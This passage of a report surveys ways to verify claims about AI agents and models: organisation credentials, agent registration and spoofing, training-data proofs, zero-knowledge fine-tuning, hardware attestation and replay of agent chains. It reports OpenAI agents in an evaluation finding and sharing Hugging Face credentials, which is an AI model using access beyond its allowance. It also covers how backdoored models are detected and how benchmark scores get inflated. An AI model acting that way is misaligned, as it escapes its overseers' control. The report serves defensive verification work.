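A supplier that receives an order from the agent can follow the signatures back to GLEIF. The checks get weaker towards the agent's end of the chain, because an outside issuer has examined the company and its representatives, but the company alone decides what authority each agent gets. GLEIF designed the credentials for organisations and the people who represent them, so the fourth step extends the original scheme.

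The LEI system also records how fully the issuer checked a company's details, which few registries do. Each record shows whether the issuer could confirm all the details from authoritative public sources, could confirm only some of them, or had to rely on what the company supplied. The record also identifies the business registry and gives a renewal date, and a company that misses its annual renewal gets the status "lapsed".

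The company's vLEI contains the LEI but not this grade, so a supplier that verifies the whole chain of signatures still has to look up the record to see the grade. Even full confirmation means only that the company exists with the stated name and address, and a fraudster can register a genuine company too.

### How weak registration is in practice

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in January 2026, had almost no barrier to registration. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found 1.5 million registered agents in the site's database but only about 17,000 owners, or roughly 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast agents could be registered, so a short program could create millions of them. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Observers who treated the membership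 figure as a count of independent AI agents were relying on a number that anyone could inflate.

Wiz's more serious finding gives the issuer-first view less support. A database setting let anyone on the internet read every agent's secret key and edit posts, so a stranger could have taken over any account. Moltbook fixed the flaws within a few hours of Wiz's first message. Perfect checks at registration would not have prevented this and might have made it worse, because readers would have had more reason to trust a hijacked account.

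Two statistics from September 2026 suggest the problem goes well beyond one hastily built website. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reported that 46% of technical leaders surveyed still used shared API keys to authenticate agents, and that spoofed agents got through on about 80% of the websites tested. Both figures come from companies that sell a remedy.

Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, ran the survey. Biometric Update gives the sample as more than 1,600 technical leaders, while Gravitee's press release (2026) describes 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents and has no figure for shared keys. The numbers may come from different rounds of the survey, but a reader can't tell from the article. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a separate survey commissioned by the identity company Strata, gives some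 support. It found that 44% of respondents used or planned to use API keys that stay the same indefinitely, and that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Reliance on keys seems common, though neither figure measures how often it led to harm.

DataDome, which sells protection against bots, describes a spoofing test in *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*. It sent a request to 698,214 websites under the name ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for a user. 79.7% of the sites let the request through without a block or a challenge, and 17.8% stopped it. DataDome concludes that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an impostor.

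That claim goes further than the test supports. Many websites admit almost any visitor, so they might have admitted the same request without the name, and DataDome's account doesn't include that comparison. The test also didn't involve an issued credential, because the name is a line of text that any program can send. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses from which the real ChatGPT-User sends its requests, so the websites could have caught the impostor by checking the address, but they didn't. Better registration would not have changed the result unless the sites also checked.

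Impersonation happens outside tests. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests falsely identified as coming from one of Meta's agents and 7.9 million falsely identified as coming from ChatGPT-User, according to IT Brief New Zealand. DataDome favours protocols in which an agent signs its requests with a key, which would make impersonation much harder, but it concedes that a compromised agent with valid credentials will pass every identity check.

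An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved genuine credentials that had not been issued to the attackers. According to Biometric Update's report on Kantara, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working Hugging Face credentials and shared access information with one another. The credentials would still have worked for the agents however carefully Hugging Face had checked the rightful holders. NIST's August post recommends credentials that expire quickly and tokens that work only alongside a secret key, so that a stolen token is useless on its own. The issuer also makes these decisions, but they concern the credential's design rather than the applicant's identity.

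### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, about a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions included how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, later said the centre usually starts such work when standards are much more mature.

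About 650 responses arrived by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's account of Galluzzo's talk. More respondents preferred extending current standards to cover agents than creating new ones. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and now takes feedback without a deadline, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use instead of AI.) The centre first wants to establish baseline requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and showing who authorised them.

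The August post, which draws on the comments, expresses more confidence about companies than about consumers. A company can give its own agents separate identities with SPIFFE and OAuth, but an online shop has little control over the agent a customer brings, and may be unable to tell it from the customer if the two share a login. In October, NIST followed with ten design principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

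This supports part of the issuer-first case. NIST agrees that agents need proper identities and describes credential sharing as a common practice that destroys accountability. But its August post spends as much space on what happens after registration, including permissions that are too broad and users who click "allow" without reading. The 650 responses show how much interest there is, but they don't measure how much fraud or error better registration would prevent, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

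### Objections to stricter registration

The obvious difficulty is cost. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, and Indicio's Trevor Butterworth has cited a Palo Alto Networks survey that found about 71 agents for every employee. At that rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have 71,000 agents, too many to check individually. Supporters can reply that an outside issuer needs to check only the company, which can then issue short-lived identities automatically. This makes the cost manageable, but outsiders must then rely on the company's own records of its agents. If only a fifth of organisations keep an up-to-date inventory, many of those records are probably poor. Convenience matters too, since NIST expects consumers to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

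Stricter registration could also exclude small operators. A student who writes a useful agent may have no company to register, and private individuals can't obtain an LEI. An honest small firm in a country with a poor business registry may be unable to get its details confirmed. The usual answer is to match the check to the risk, so that an unverified agent could read public pages but not move money. That works only if services keep admitting unverified agents, and admitting only approved issuers is simpler. Supporters of stricter registration can also point out that companies without a good way to identify agents may ban them. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised outside agents after unintended purchases and account changes, Biometric Update reports. Delta lets agents book through a customer's own account and holds the customer responsible, which requires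 no new registry.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that instructions to an agent can reveal much more than a browsing history does. A person might ask for a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent shows the same identifier everywhere, separate services could combine what they know about its owner.

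Flanagan answers that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Some verifiable credentials let the holder reveal a single fact, such as that a buyer may spend enough for this purchase, without giving the buyer's name or spending limit. The agent can also use a different identifier with each service, which protects honest users but makes it harder for services to warn one another about dishonest users. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. When something goes wrong, somebody has to be able to find the agent's owner. The issuer could keep the owner's name and disclose it only in a dispute, provided users trust the issuer to refuse other requests.

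That gives issuers considerable power, and so does any list of who counts as an issuer. Indicio argues that the operator of a central registry of agents would see every booking and could charge for every check, and that all the agents would stop working if the registry failed. Indicio sells the alternative, but its technical point is sound. A service can check a signed credential itself and download the complete list of revoked ones, so the issuer never learns where the holder used the credential. There can also be several trust lists, and each service can choose which to accept.

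Spreading out the checks this way doesn't settle who decides which issuers to admit. GLEIF is the single root of the vLEI system, so a firm it turns down cannot issue vLEIs. Competing lists would limit that power, but smaller services would probably copy whichever list the largest platforms use. The operator of a popular list might hesitate to remove a careless issuer that had registered millions of agents, because those agents would all stop working at once.

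## The case for replacing statements with proofs and tests

Issuers and trust list operators have power because relying parties usually can't check a claim for themselves. Some researchers want to change that by letting relying parties redo the work behind a claim or test whether it holds. In a simple case, Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion that produced a quantized model and got an identical file, so they no longer needed to trust the model's publisher.

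Repeating the training of a large model can cost millions of dollars and still won't produce an identical file. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of the training, or to have a computer produce evidence during it.

### Re-running parts of a training run

The first such method, proof of learning, dates from 2021 and was meant to help settle disputes over who owns a model. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, including checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training between checkpoints. A thief who has only the finished model would struggle to produce a matching transcript.

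Other researchers soon found ways to forge such a proof. A forger could choose starting weights that were already close to the finished model, or construct data that pushed the weights in a chosen direction. The scheme also assumed that a forger would spend less on computing than the original trainer did. That assumption is reasonable for a thief, but not for a company that trained the model itself and wants to hide some of the training data.

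Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this harder problem, which they call proof of training data. A verifier should nearly always accept a truthful account of the data and nearly always reject a false one. Their method works like this:

1. The trainer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a short random number, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ r).
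2. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. It also selects some items to hold back from training.
3. The trainer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment of the run.
4. The trainer gives the verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and data order follow from it.
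6. The verifier runs inexpensive tests on every segment.
7. The verifier re-runs any suspicious segments, and perhaps a few random ones, and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The seed blocks the earlier forgeries because changing even one character of one item changes the seed, which then produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated item order. No known method is better than trial and error for finding a false dataset that leads to the same model.

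The comparison in step 7 must allow for small differences between machines. The verifier measures the distance between the re-run weights and the reported weights, then divides it by the average distance the weights moved in the two runs of the segment. The segment passes if this ratio is small. A looser tolerance lets more cheating through, but a stricter one fails more honest trainers.

One of the tests in step 6 relies on memorisation. A model usually predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. An item's memorisation score is the model's average loss (its prediction error) on the held-back items minus its loss on that item. The score should jump at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the item and then fade, but an invented checkpoint has no such jump.

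The verifier can also use these scores to calculate the largest share of the declared data that a trainer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of held-back items have jumps below a certain level. If 4% of the declared training items also fall below it, the trainer skipped at most about 40% of the declared items (4% divided by 10%). This is only an upper limit, so a high figure is a reason to re-run the segment rather than proof of cheating.

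Choi and colleagues tried their tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion, all very small by current standards. They simulated four kinds of cheating:

| What the trainer does | What the tests find |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and memorisation of earlier data stops at the join |
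| Hides the join with blends of the checkpoints on either side | The blended checkpoints lack the usual memorisation |
| Trains on extra data without declaring it | The memorisation test finds nothing, but re-running the segment exposes the difference |
| Skips some of the declared data | The memorisation test picks up even 5% |

With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests cost about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Re-running segments costs extra.

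### How many steps a verifier has to re-run

Suppose a trainer has faked 5% of the steps, and re-running a faked step always exposes it. If a verifier re-runs 60 steps chosen at random, the chance that all of them are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Sixty checks work about as well for ten million steps as for ten thousand.

Rarer cheating is much harder to find. If the trainer faked 1% of the steps, the verifier would find a fake only 45% of the time with 60 checks, and would need 299 checks to reach 95%. Choi and colleagues trained their GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps, and if one of those were fake, a verifier making 60 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it.

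To check a single step, a verifier also needs the weights saved just before and after it. Choi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divides the run into 18 segments. Sixty random steps would fall in about 17 of them, so the verifier would have to repeat nearly the whole run. Saving the weights at every step would avoid this but take an enormous amount of storage. For future work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could re-run a chosen segment and save checkpoints closer together for the verifier to check in the same way.

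A verifier that first re-runs the segments where the weights moved unusually far is more efficient than one that chooses segments at random, because undeclared data concentrated in a few segments tends to cause such movement. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments can still go unnoticed, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or the small additions that might plant a back door. This gap is serious because a publisher or an author often wants to know about one particular book or archive. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats proving that a given dataset was not used as an unsolved problem.

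The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, because the trainer can't compute a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, so this kind of proof would cover only part of the training of many current models.

Finally, the verifier needs suitable hardware and access to the trainer's data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Few companies would open their data to every customer, so a regulator or an auditor would probably do the checking. Everyone else would still rely on a signed statement, but one backed by much better evidence.

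### Proving a calculation without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without handing over the data or revealing anything beyond the statement's truth. To prove a calculation, a program turns it into a long list of equations and produces a short proof that the prover knows numbers satisfying all of them.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, apply this to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. They limit the computation needed by using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to them.

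Before training, the trainer publishes three hashes. The first identifies the base model. The second identifies a manifest that lists the permitted licences, the filters and the training settings. The third is the top hash of a Merkle tree (the structure Sigstore's log also uses) that contains every training example. Each entry includes the example's text and fields for its source, licence and preprocessing.

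For each training step, the trainer then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the update started from the weights the previous step produced and followed the declared procedure within a stated rounding error. Software combines these proofs into a single proof for the whole run.

| Measurement | Smaller LoRA matrices (rank 8) | Larger LoRA matrices (rank 16) |
|---|---|---|
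| Time to prove one step | 16.8 seconds | 31.2 seconds |
| Peak memory | 23.6 GB | 37.9 GB |
| Time to check the final proof | 0.18 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it. Producing it takes much longer than checking it. One pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps. At 16.8 seconds per proof, proving the steps one after another would take about 14.6 hours, though several machines working in parallel would shorten this.

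These are the developers' own measurements, and the proving times look surprisingly low. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) reports that another system needs about two minutes to prove that a seven-billion-parameter model produced one output. A training step involves more computation per example and processes a whole batch of examples. A smaller model could explain the difference, but someone else should reproduce the result before a regulator relies on it.

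Even a perfect proof would not show that the data came from the stated source. Suppose a trainer copies a thousand paywalled articles and types "public domain" in the licence field. The articles enter the tree with that label, and the proof correctly confirms that every example had a permitted licence value, without any input from whoever wrote them. Akgül and colleagues acknowledge that captured provenance is "only as good as what pipelines expose".

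The system can also prove that a trainer respected a quota, such as a 5% limit on medical text. But it counts labels, so a patient's letter labelled as general text wouldn't count towards the limit. The proof also starts from the base model, so it doesn't cover the data that model was trained on.

Keeping the data private can make such errors harder to find. A verifier using Choi and colleagues' method has the articles and might notice a newspaper's name in them, whereas a verifier who receives only a zero-knowledge proof cannot read the data.

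### Asking the processor which program ran

Hardware attestation is a much cheaper way to get evidence about a calculation. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's own software. Suppose a hospital wants an agent on a rented server to summarise patient records:

1. The hospital sends the server a new random number.
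2. The processor hashes the code in the protected area. It signs a report containing that hash, its firmware version, the random number and a public key that the code has just created.
3. The server returns the report with certificates from the processor's manufacturer.
4. The hospital, or a verifier it trusts, follows the signature back to the manufacturer, confirms the random number, and compares the code and firmware with approved versions.
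5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the records with the public key from the report, so that only the code in the protected area can read them.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys six such technologies. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. This makes it easier to move an existing agent into the protected area but means trusting more code. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where large models usually run.

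When Akgül and colleagues ran the software that controls their fine-tuning inside a protected area, the running time increased by only 3–6%. But the hospital still has to trust a statement, now from the manufacturer instead of the cloud company, and assume that nobody has extracted the processor's signing key. Anyone who did could sign a report about code that never ran, and that report would pass the check in step 4.

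A correct report also shows only which code is running. The hospital has to know which program the approved hash refers to and whether that program does its job properly. If the agent looks up drug interactions on an outside website, the website or the connection to it may be unprotected.

Verification gets harder when the agent passes work to others. The hospital has checked the first agent, but that agent may send some records to a second agent on another company's server. The first agent can request a report from the second, but the hospital then needs to know which code the first agent accepts, how recently it checked the second, and whether the second passed the work on again. Forough and colleagues list combining attestations across a chain of agents as an open problem. They consider several of the hardware components mature enough for targeted use, but find no widely established framework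 that connects them end to end.

### When one agent in a chain can't be checked

Most companies that offer models over the internet don't supply hardware reports. Zhou, of Genupixel Technology, proposes replaying an agent's work instead. An auditor runs the agent's declared model on the input the agent received and compares the result with the agent's original output. The agent's certificate states whether its outputs are fully reproducible, statistically reproducible or not reproducible.

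Zhou's main theorem concerns a chain that starts with a person or organisation at position 0, followed by agents 1 to n. Its "chain verifiability depth" is the position of the first agent with no commitment to reproducibility, or n if there is no such agent. If the depth k is less than n, nobody can verify that the output of any agent after k came from a legitimate chain of computation starting at position 0, even if all the later agents are fully reproducible.

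Suppose nobody can replay the second agent in a chain of five. An auditor can replay the third agent and confirm that it handled its input correctly, but that input came from the second agent, which may have used a different model or invented its answer. The fourth and fifth agents' outputs are uncertain for the same reason. A valid delegated token wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because a token shows only what the second agent was allowed to do.

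The definition has a small flaw, because the depth is n both when all the agents are reproducible and when all but the last are. An auditor therefore can't tell from the depth alone whether anyone can check the final answer.

Zhou assumes an attacker who can intercept messages, create agents, take over a limited number of existing ones and change their tools without permission. The attacker can't compromise the people, organisations or certificate authorities in the system, forge signatures or break hash functions. Each sender signs a hash of what it sends, so an agent can't invent an input for the auditor to replay. If one of these records is missing, the auditor can't trace the work past that point.

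The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and its practical meaning is narrower than it may sound. An output that nobody can trace may still be right. If the second agent reported a printer's price, the buyer can check it with the seller. Zhou also lets a chain recover at a checkpoint, where a person reviews the work, attested hardware performs it, or a second execution confirms it. Being able to replay a chain doesn't guarantee that its answer is true. If an honest agent reads false information on a web page, replaying the agent with the same page will give the same false answer.

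Many agents may also be hard to replay. Zhou ran nine models with the usual source of randomness turned off and measured what share of characters matched when a model answered the same prompt twice. The average ranged from 98.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. Answers from different models matched on 11.4% of characters. The measure is strict, since one extra word near the start shifts everything after it. Still, it shows little difference between a genuine rerun of Kimi and an answer from another model. Zhou recommends putting the more reproducible models in the middle of a chain, where a failure affects the most agents.

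An auditor can compensate for some of this by testing more prompts. The arithmetic is the same as for re-running training steps. If a possible substitute passes on 200 random prompts, the auditor can be 99% confident that it would fail on no more than 2.3% of similar prompts. A model that misbehaves only when it sees one customer's name could still pass. Zhou trained several models with back doors and detected nearly all of them, because the extra training had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou concedes that subtler methods might avoid such changes.

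### Tests of skill that anyone can repeat

Replaying an agent can confirm that it ran its declared model, but that model may be bad at the job. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) starts with an agent that advertises a skill in summarising contracts and returns a fluent summary that confuses which party has to compensate the other. Its agent card looks identical to a competent agent's. If buyers can't tell the two apart, developers who spend money on reliability earn nothing extra, and careless developers take over the market.

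Errors also accumulate when agents delegate. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time.

Mittal wants agents to publish test results instead of bare claims. An agent might state that it summarises a certain type of clause correctly 91% of the time, name the benchmark and the model version, note that it does worse on long documents, and give the claim's expiry date. An independent tester, which Mittal calls an attester, would run a public benchmark and publish a signed transcript with enough detail for anyone to repeat the run. The transcripts would go into a transparency log.

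The attester could also post a bond. If someone repeated the test and found that the score was inflated, the bond would compensate customers harmed by the inflated score. Customers could test an agent themselves with tasks whose answers they already know, and stop trusting attesters whose scores are repeatedly too high.

Mittal shows formally that honest advertising can be stable if keeping up a false claim costs more than it gains. Whether a bond meets this condition depends on how often anyone checks. If an attester earns $1,000 from an inflated score and an audit has a one-in-20 chance of exposing it, the bond has to be worth more than $20,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Honest attesters have to put up the same amount, which could exclude small ones.

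A repeatable test can also give a misleading score without any false entries in the log. An agent that is right 88% of the time will score at least 91 out of 100 in about 22% of attempts. If its developer runs the test five times independently, at least one run has roughly a 70% chance of reaching 91, and the developer can publish only that run. Someone who repeats it with the same questions and random settings may get the same lucky result. To detect this, an auditor would need new questions or a log of every attempt.

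The proposal is untested. In Mittal's simulation, the market collapsed without the scheme and stayed healthy with it, but the simulation called no language models, and Mittal assumed how reliable each agent was. Mittal also accepts that an agent's developer and an attester can profit from colluding until customers notice, and that repeating a test won't expose a biased choice of questions. Mittal acknowledges that customers must still trust the attester's word when tests have to stay private or results vary too much to reproduce.

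## The case for keeping verification status attached to each claim

Many claims will never get a proof or a test. Nobody can run a benchmark to find out whether a photographer agreed to a licence, and a company with a million licensed images won't telephone a million photographers. Some researchers therefore want every claim to carry its verification status, a record of whether anyone checked it and, if so, who, how and when. People further down the chain could then use an unchecked claim for low-stakes work and refuse to rely on it for anything more serious. A record for an imaginary image dataset might look like this:

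| Claim | Verification status | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset has 50,000 images | A program counted the files on 3 June | Any |
| A city museum supplied the images | The museum confirmed this in 2024, and the dataset has grown since | Rely on it for the 2024 version only |
| The licence allows commercial use | The publisher stated this, and nobody has checked | Research now, a product only after a check |

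A claim's verification status has to be stored with the claim, because a separate warning can disappear in copying, as licence notices do. Hu found in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) that the mark "unverified" can also be lost when one AI agent passes a claim to another. For AI agents that write scientific papers, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim as its own item, with its evidence and the result of any check identified separately. An agent can then keep, revise or reject the claim in later drafts, and a reviewer can list every claim in the final draft whose evidence doesn't exist or whose value differs from the cited measurement.

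### How a model's opinion becomes an observation

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how an agent's own software can make a guess indistinguishable from a fact. It defines a claim's warrant as a pair, ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations behind the claim and I is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm.

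Semantic laundering happens under four conditions:

1. A claim has a weak warrant.
2. It passes through a boundary, such as a call to a tool or another model.
3. A claim with a strong warrant comes out.
4. Nothing in between added an observation or a validated rule.

Taken literally, the last two conditions conflict, because a warrant made of observations and rules can't get stronger without new ones. "Strong" therefore has to mean that the system treats the claim as well supported, whether or not it is.

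Their main example is an agent that can consult a "risk expert" before it recommends an action. The expert is a second language model behind a tool interface:

1. The agent's model asks the tool to assess Task X.
2. The tool passes the question to the second model.
3. The second model replies "High risk" without consulting any records.
4. The agent's software files the reply as a tool result, exactly as it would file a row from a database.
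5. The agent's model bases its recommendation on that result.

An auditor who later asks why the agent advised against the task will learn that a risk tool reported high risk, but there will be no observations to show what led the tool to that answer. The second model's uncertainty can also be lost. In a medical version of the example, a model suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65, the software records the suggestion as an observation, and the system may then state the diagnosis as fact.

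Romanchuk and Bondar's remedy is to label every tool with one of three classes:

| Tool class | What the tool does | Examples | Can its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the state of the outside world | Database query, sensor | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms existing observations by fixed rules | Sorting, filtering | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | Language model | No |

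If a developer labels the risk expert as a generator, the software can record that a model estimated a high risk. The estimate then keeps its weak status, whichever channel it came through.

The observer class needs more care than Romanchuk and Bondar give it. A database query returns only what somebody entered, which may include a publisher's false licence label. Software that recorded the result as an observation about the licence would present the publisher's unverified claim as verified.

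### How much the theorem proves

Romanchuk and Bondar also offer what they call a theorem of inevitable self-licensing. It has three assumptions about a system:

1. It treats the agent's statements and the tools' outputs as interchangeable.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It decides whether to assert a statement, assert it conditionally or refuse it, and statements from language models can influence that decision.

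They conclude that such a system can't avoid circular justification. In their proof, one model makes a statement, a second model comments on it through a tool, and the comment helps decide the status of the first statement.

The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. Once a system counts model output as observation and lets it affect the status of other model output, one model's output can support another's, and vice versa. "Inevitable" is also too strong, since an agent whose only tool is a thermometer could meet all three assumptions and never consult a second model. The argument does show designers that such a system has no safeguard against circular support and that using a better second model won't add one.

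Romanchuk and Bondar limit the theorem to systems that meet its assumptions, and they say most current agent software does. They support this with three well-known designs and some sample code. The paper reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents launder claims this way.

The proof also relies on an unstated premise, that two language models amount to a single process. But two human witnesses don't vouch for each other circularly just because both give testimony. Their agreement is suspect if one is repeating the other or if both heard the story from the same person. A second model that searches an accident database the first model never saw adds new observations, which strengthen the warrant by Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition. Their rule that a generator's output always stays weak would discard that evidence. It would be better to store the database entries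 as observations and the model's reading of them as a separate, weaker claim.

In rough outline, *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a program checks exact claims, such as that a customer's savings goal is $20,000, against stored values. A claim that needs interpretation goes to a model that sees only the claim and the cited source, not the reasoning of the model that made the claim. If the system can't retrieve the source, it rejects the claim. Withholding the first model's reasoning removes one way for its mistake to influence the second model, although both could still misread the same passage.

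A second model's check is less useful the more its errors overlap with the first model's. Suppose the first model makes 100 claims, 80 of them right, and the second approves 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It approves 72 right claims and 4 wrong ones, so about 95% of the approved claims are right. If the second model shares all the first model's mistakes and approves everything, only 80% of the approved claims are right. Romanchuk and Bondar cite research showing that models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own output, so some overlap is likely. A status record should therefore identify the checker and the evidence it used, because "a second model agreed" is too vague to be of much use.

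### Formats that carry a status

Identity providers already have a format that separates checked claims from unchecked ones. *OpenID Identity Assurance Schema Definition 1.0* (Lodderstedt, Fett and colleagues, 2024) defines a container called verified_claims. One part holds the claims, such as a person's name and date of birth, and the other describes how the issuer verified them. A customer's surname might go into the container after a bank employee inspects an identity card, while a nickname that the customer typed stays outside. This separation prevents software that follows the format from confusing the two kinds of claim.

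The container has an optional field for four main types of evidence: a document such as a passport, an electronic record from a recognised source such as a bank, a statement by a recognised person who vouches for the customer, and an electronic signature. Each entry can include how the check was done, which organisation did it and the date.

A companion specification, *OpenID Connect for Identity Assurance 1.0* (2024), lets relying parties request claims that were verified in a particular way or within a particular period. One example request is limited to customers whom staff identified in person at a bank branch using an identity card or passport. Another is limited to checks made within the past 63,113,852 seconds, or about two years. The age limit gives relying parties some protection against stale claims, and an issuer whose check is too old can ask the customer to repeat verification.

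The schema covers people, so a version for datasets would need other types of evidence, such as a dated copy of a website's terms or a letter from the rights holder.

*Content Credentials*, a format from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), records each statement about an image, video or other media file as an assertion. Software bundles the assertions and signs the bundle on the signer's behalf. The format separates assertions that the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere. For example, a picture agency might create an assertion that it cropped a photograph and gather the photographer's account of where the photograph was taken. Readers could then hold the agency responsible for the first statement without assuming that it had confirmed the second.

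That split records where an assertion came from, not whether anyone checked it. The agency could be wrong about its own edit while the photographer is right about the location. According to C2PA, a valid credential shows that the data is well formed, untampered and comes from a signer on a recognised trust list, not that it is true. An application that displayed the whole bundle under a single green tick would therefore hide a distinction that the format preserves.

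### Recording gaps and disagreements

Attaching a verification status to each claim still leaves a problem when several organisations hold different parts of the evidence. Li and Xia, of China Mobile, give the example of a company's agent that renews a cloud service. The provider sees a properly authenticated request, but not the employee's original instruction or the limits on the agent. The company can supply a log, but the provider would then be relying on the company's own record to confirm what the company says.

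In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) propose a "trust-evidence envelope" for each such action. It starts with a manifest that identifies the task, the organisations involved and the party that will rely on the evidence. Each organisation then adds its own signed statements about who authorised the action, which policy applied and what happened. Nobody can overwrite anyone else's statement, and a correction is a new entry that refers to the old one.

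A verifier marks an event as a gap if its record is missing, replayed, contradictory or impossible to verify. Suppose a company's software recorded that it blocked a subscription renewal, while the provider's system recorded a new subscription. The envelope keeps both records, and the conflict stays visible until someone resolves it. If the service that reports whether an authorisation is still valid is unavailable, the result is "uncertain" rather than a pass.

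Li and Xia recognise that a hacked system could sign a false record and place it in a well-formed envelope, which they call evidence laundering. They therefore want support beyond the producer's own signature, such as a record from the other party, a working way to challenge the claim, or a review by a qualified assessor who states what they examined and what they left out. None of this helps if all the accepted sources collude. Verifiers can also notice a missing record only if they know to expect one, so an event that nobody else saw could be left out without detection.

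Li and Xia have not built a prototype of their proposal and have no results. They work through three scenarios and suggest how others could test an implementation.

Even a complete record can contain a mistaken judgement about what supports what. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, review 71 works on agent traces, the records of what an agent read, did and wrote during a task. They sort the links in a trace by origin:

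| Origin of the link | Example | What makes it weaker or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The agent's software logs that the agent opened a web page | Anyone can confirm it from the log |
| Inferred | A reviewer or another model decides that the page supports the answer | It is a judgement, which may be wrong |
| Declared | The agent cites the page as its source | It is the agent's own report, the weakest of the three |

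Signing the whole trace makes all three links equally hard to alter, but the reviewer may still have misread the page. Wang and colleagues write that an attested trace "can still contain an incorrect inferred edge", where an edge is a link between two items. A single status for the whole trace would hide such an error, so each link needs its own status. Wang and colleagues also found no established protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, so for now a reader usually has to trust whoever holds the log.

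### Who decides that a claim is verified

The issuer usually sets the status, so a careless or dishonest issuer can easily make its claims look better. The only detail about a check that the OpenID schema requires is the name of the trust framework, the set of rules the issuer follows. An issuer can put a person's name in the verified container and cite an anti-money-laundering law without stating which documents it saw. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow this because some frameworks come with strong guarantees. Under the EU's eIDAS rules, for example, a member state accepts liability for the identities that its approved system confirms. Outside such a framework, a relying party should ask for the evidence and treat a bare "verified" as the issuer's opinion.

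*Pramana* (2026) makes false labels easier to catch by requiring an agent to label each claim as a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation, each with its own check. For a measurement, the relying party fetches the source record and compares the value. For an inference, it replays the reasoning from the earlier claims. An agent could still label a guess as a measurement, but it would have to name a source, and the false label would stand unless someone with access to that source checked it and found the mismatch.

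*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents in which the receiver, rather than the sender, decides the status of each claim. A separate service keeps a log that the agents cannot write to, and the receiver compares each claim with it. A claim is proven if records from someone other than the sending agent establish it, failed if it is malformed or the records contradict it, and unproven otherwise. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report is always unproven. The receiver also has to disregard names that the agent chose, because an agent could label an action "refund-81-approved" when the person had only approved reading a file.

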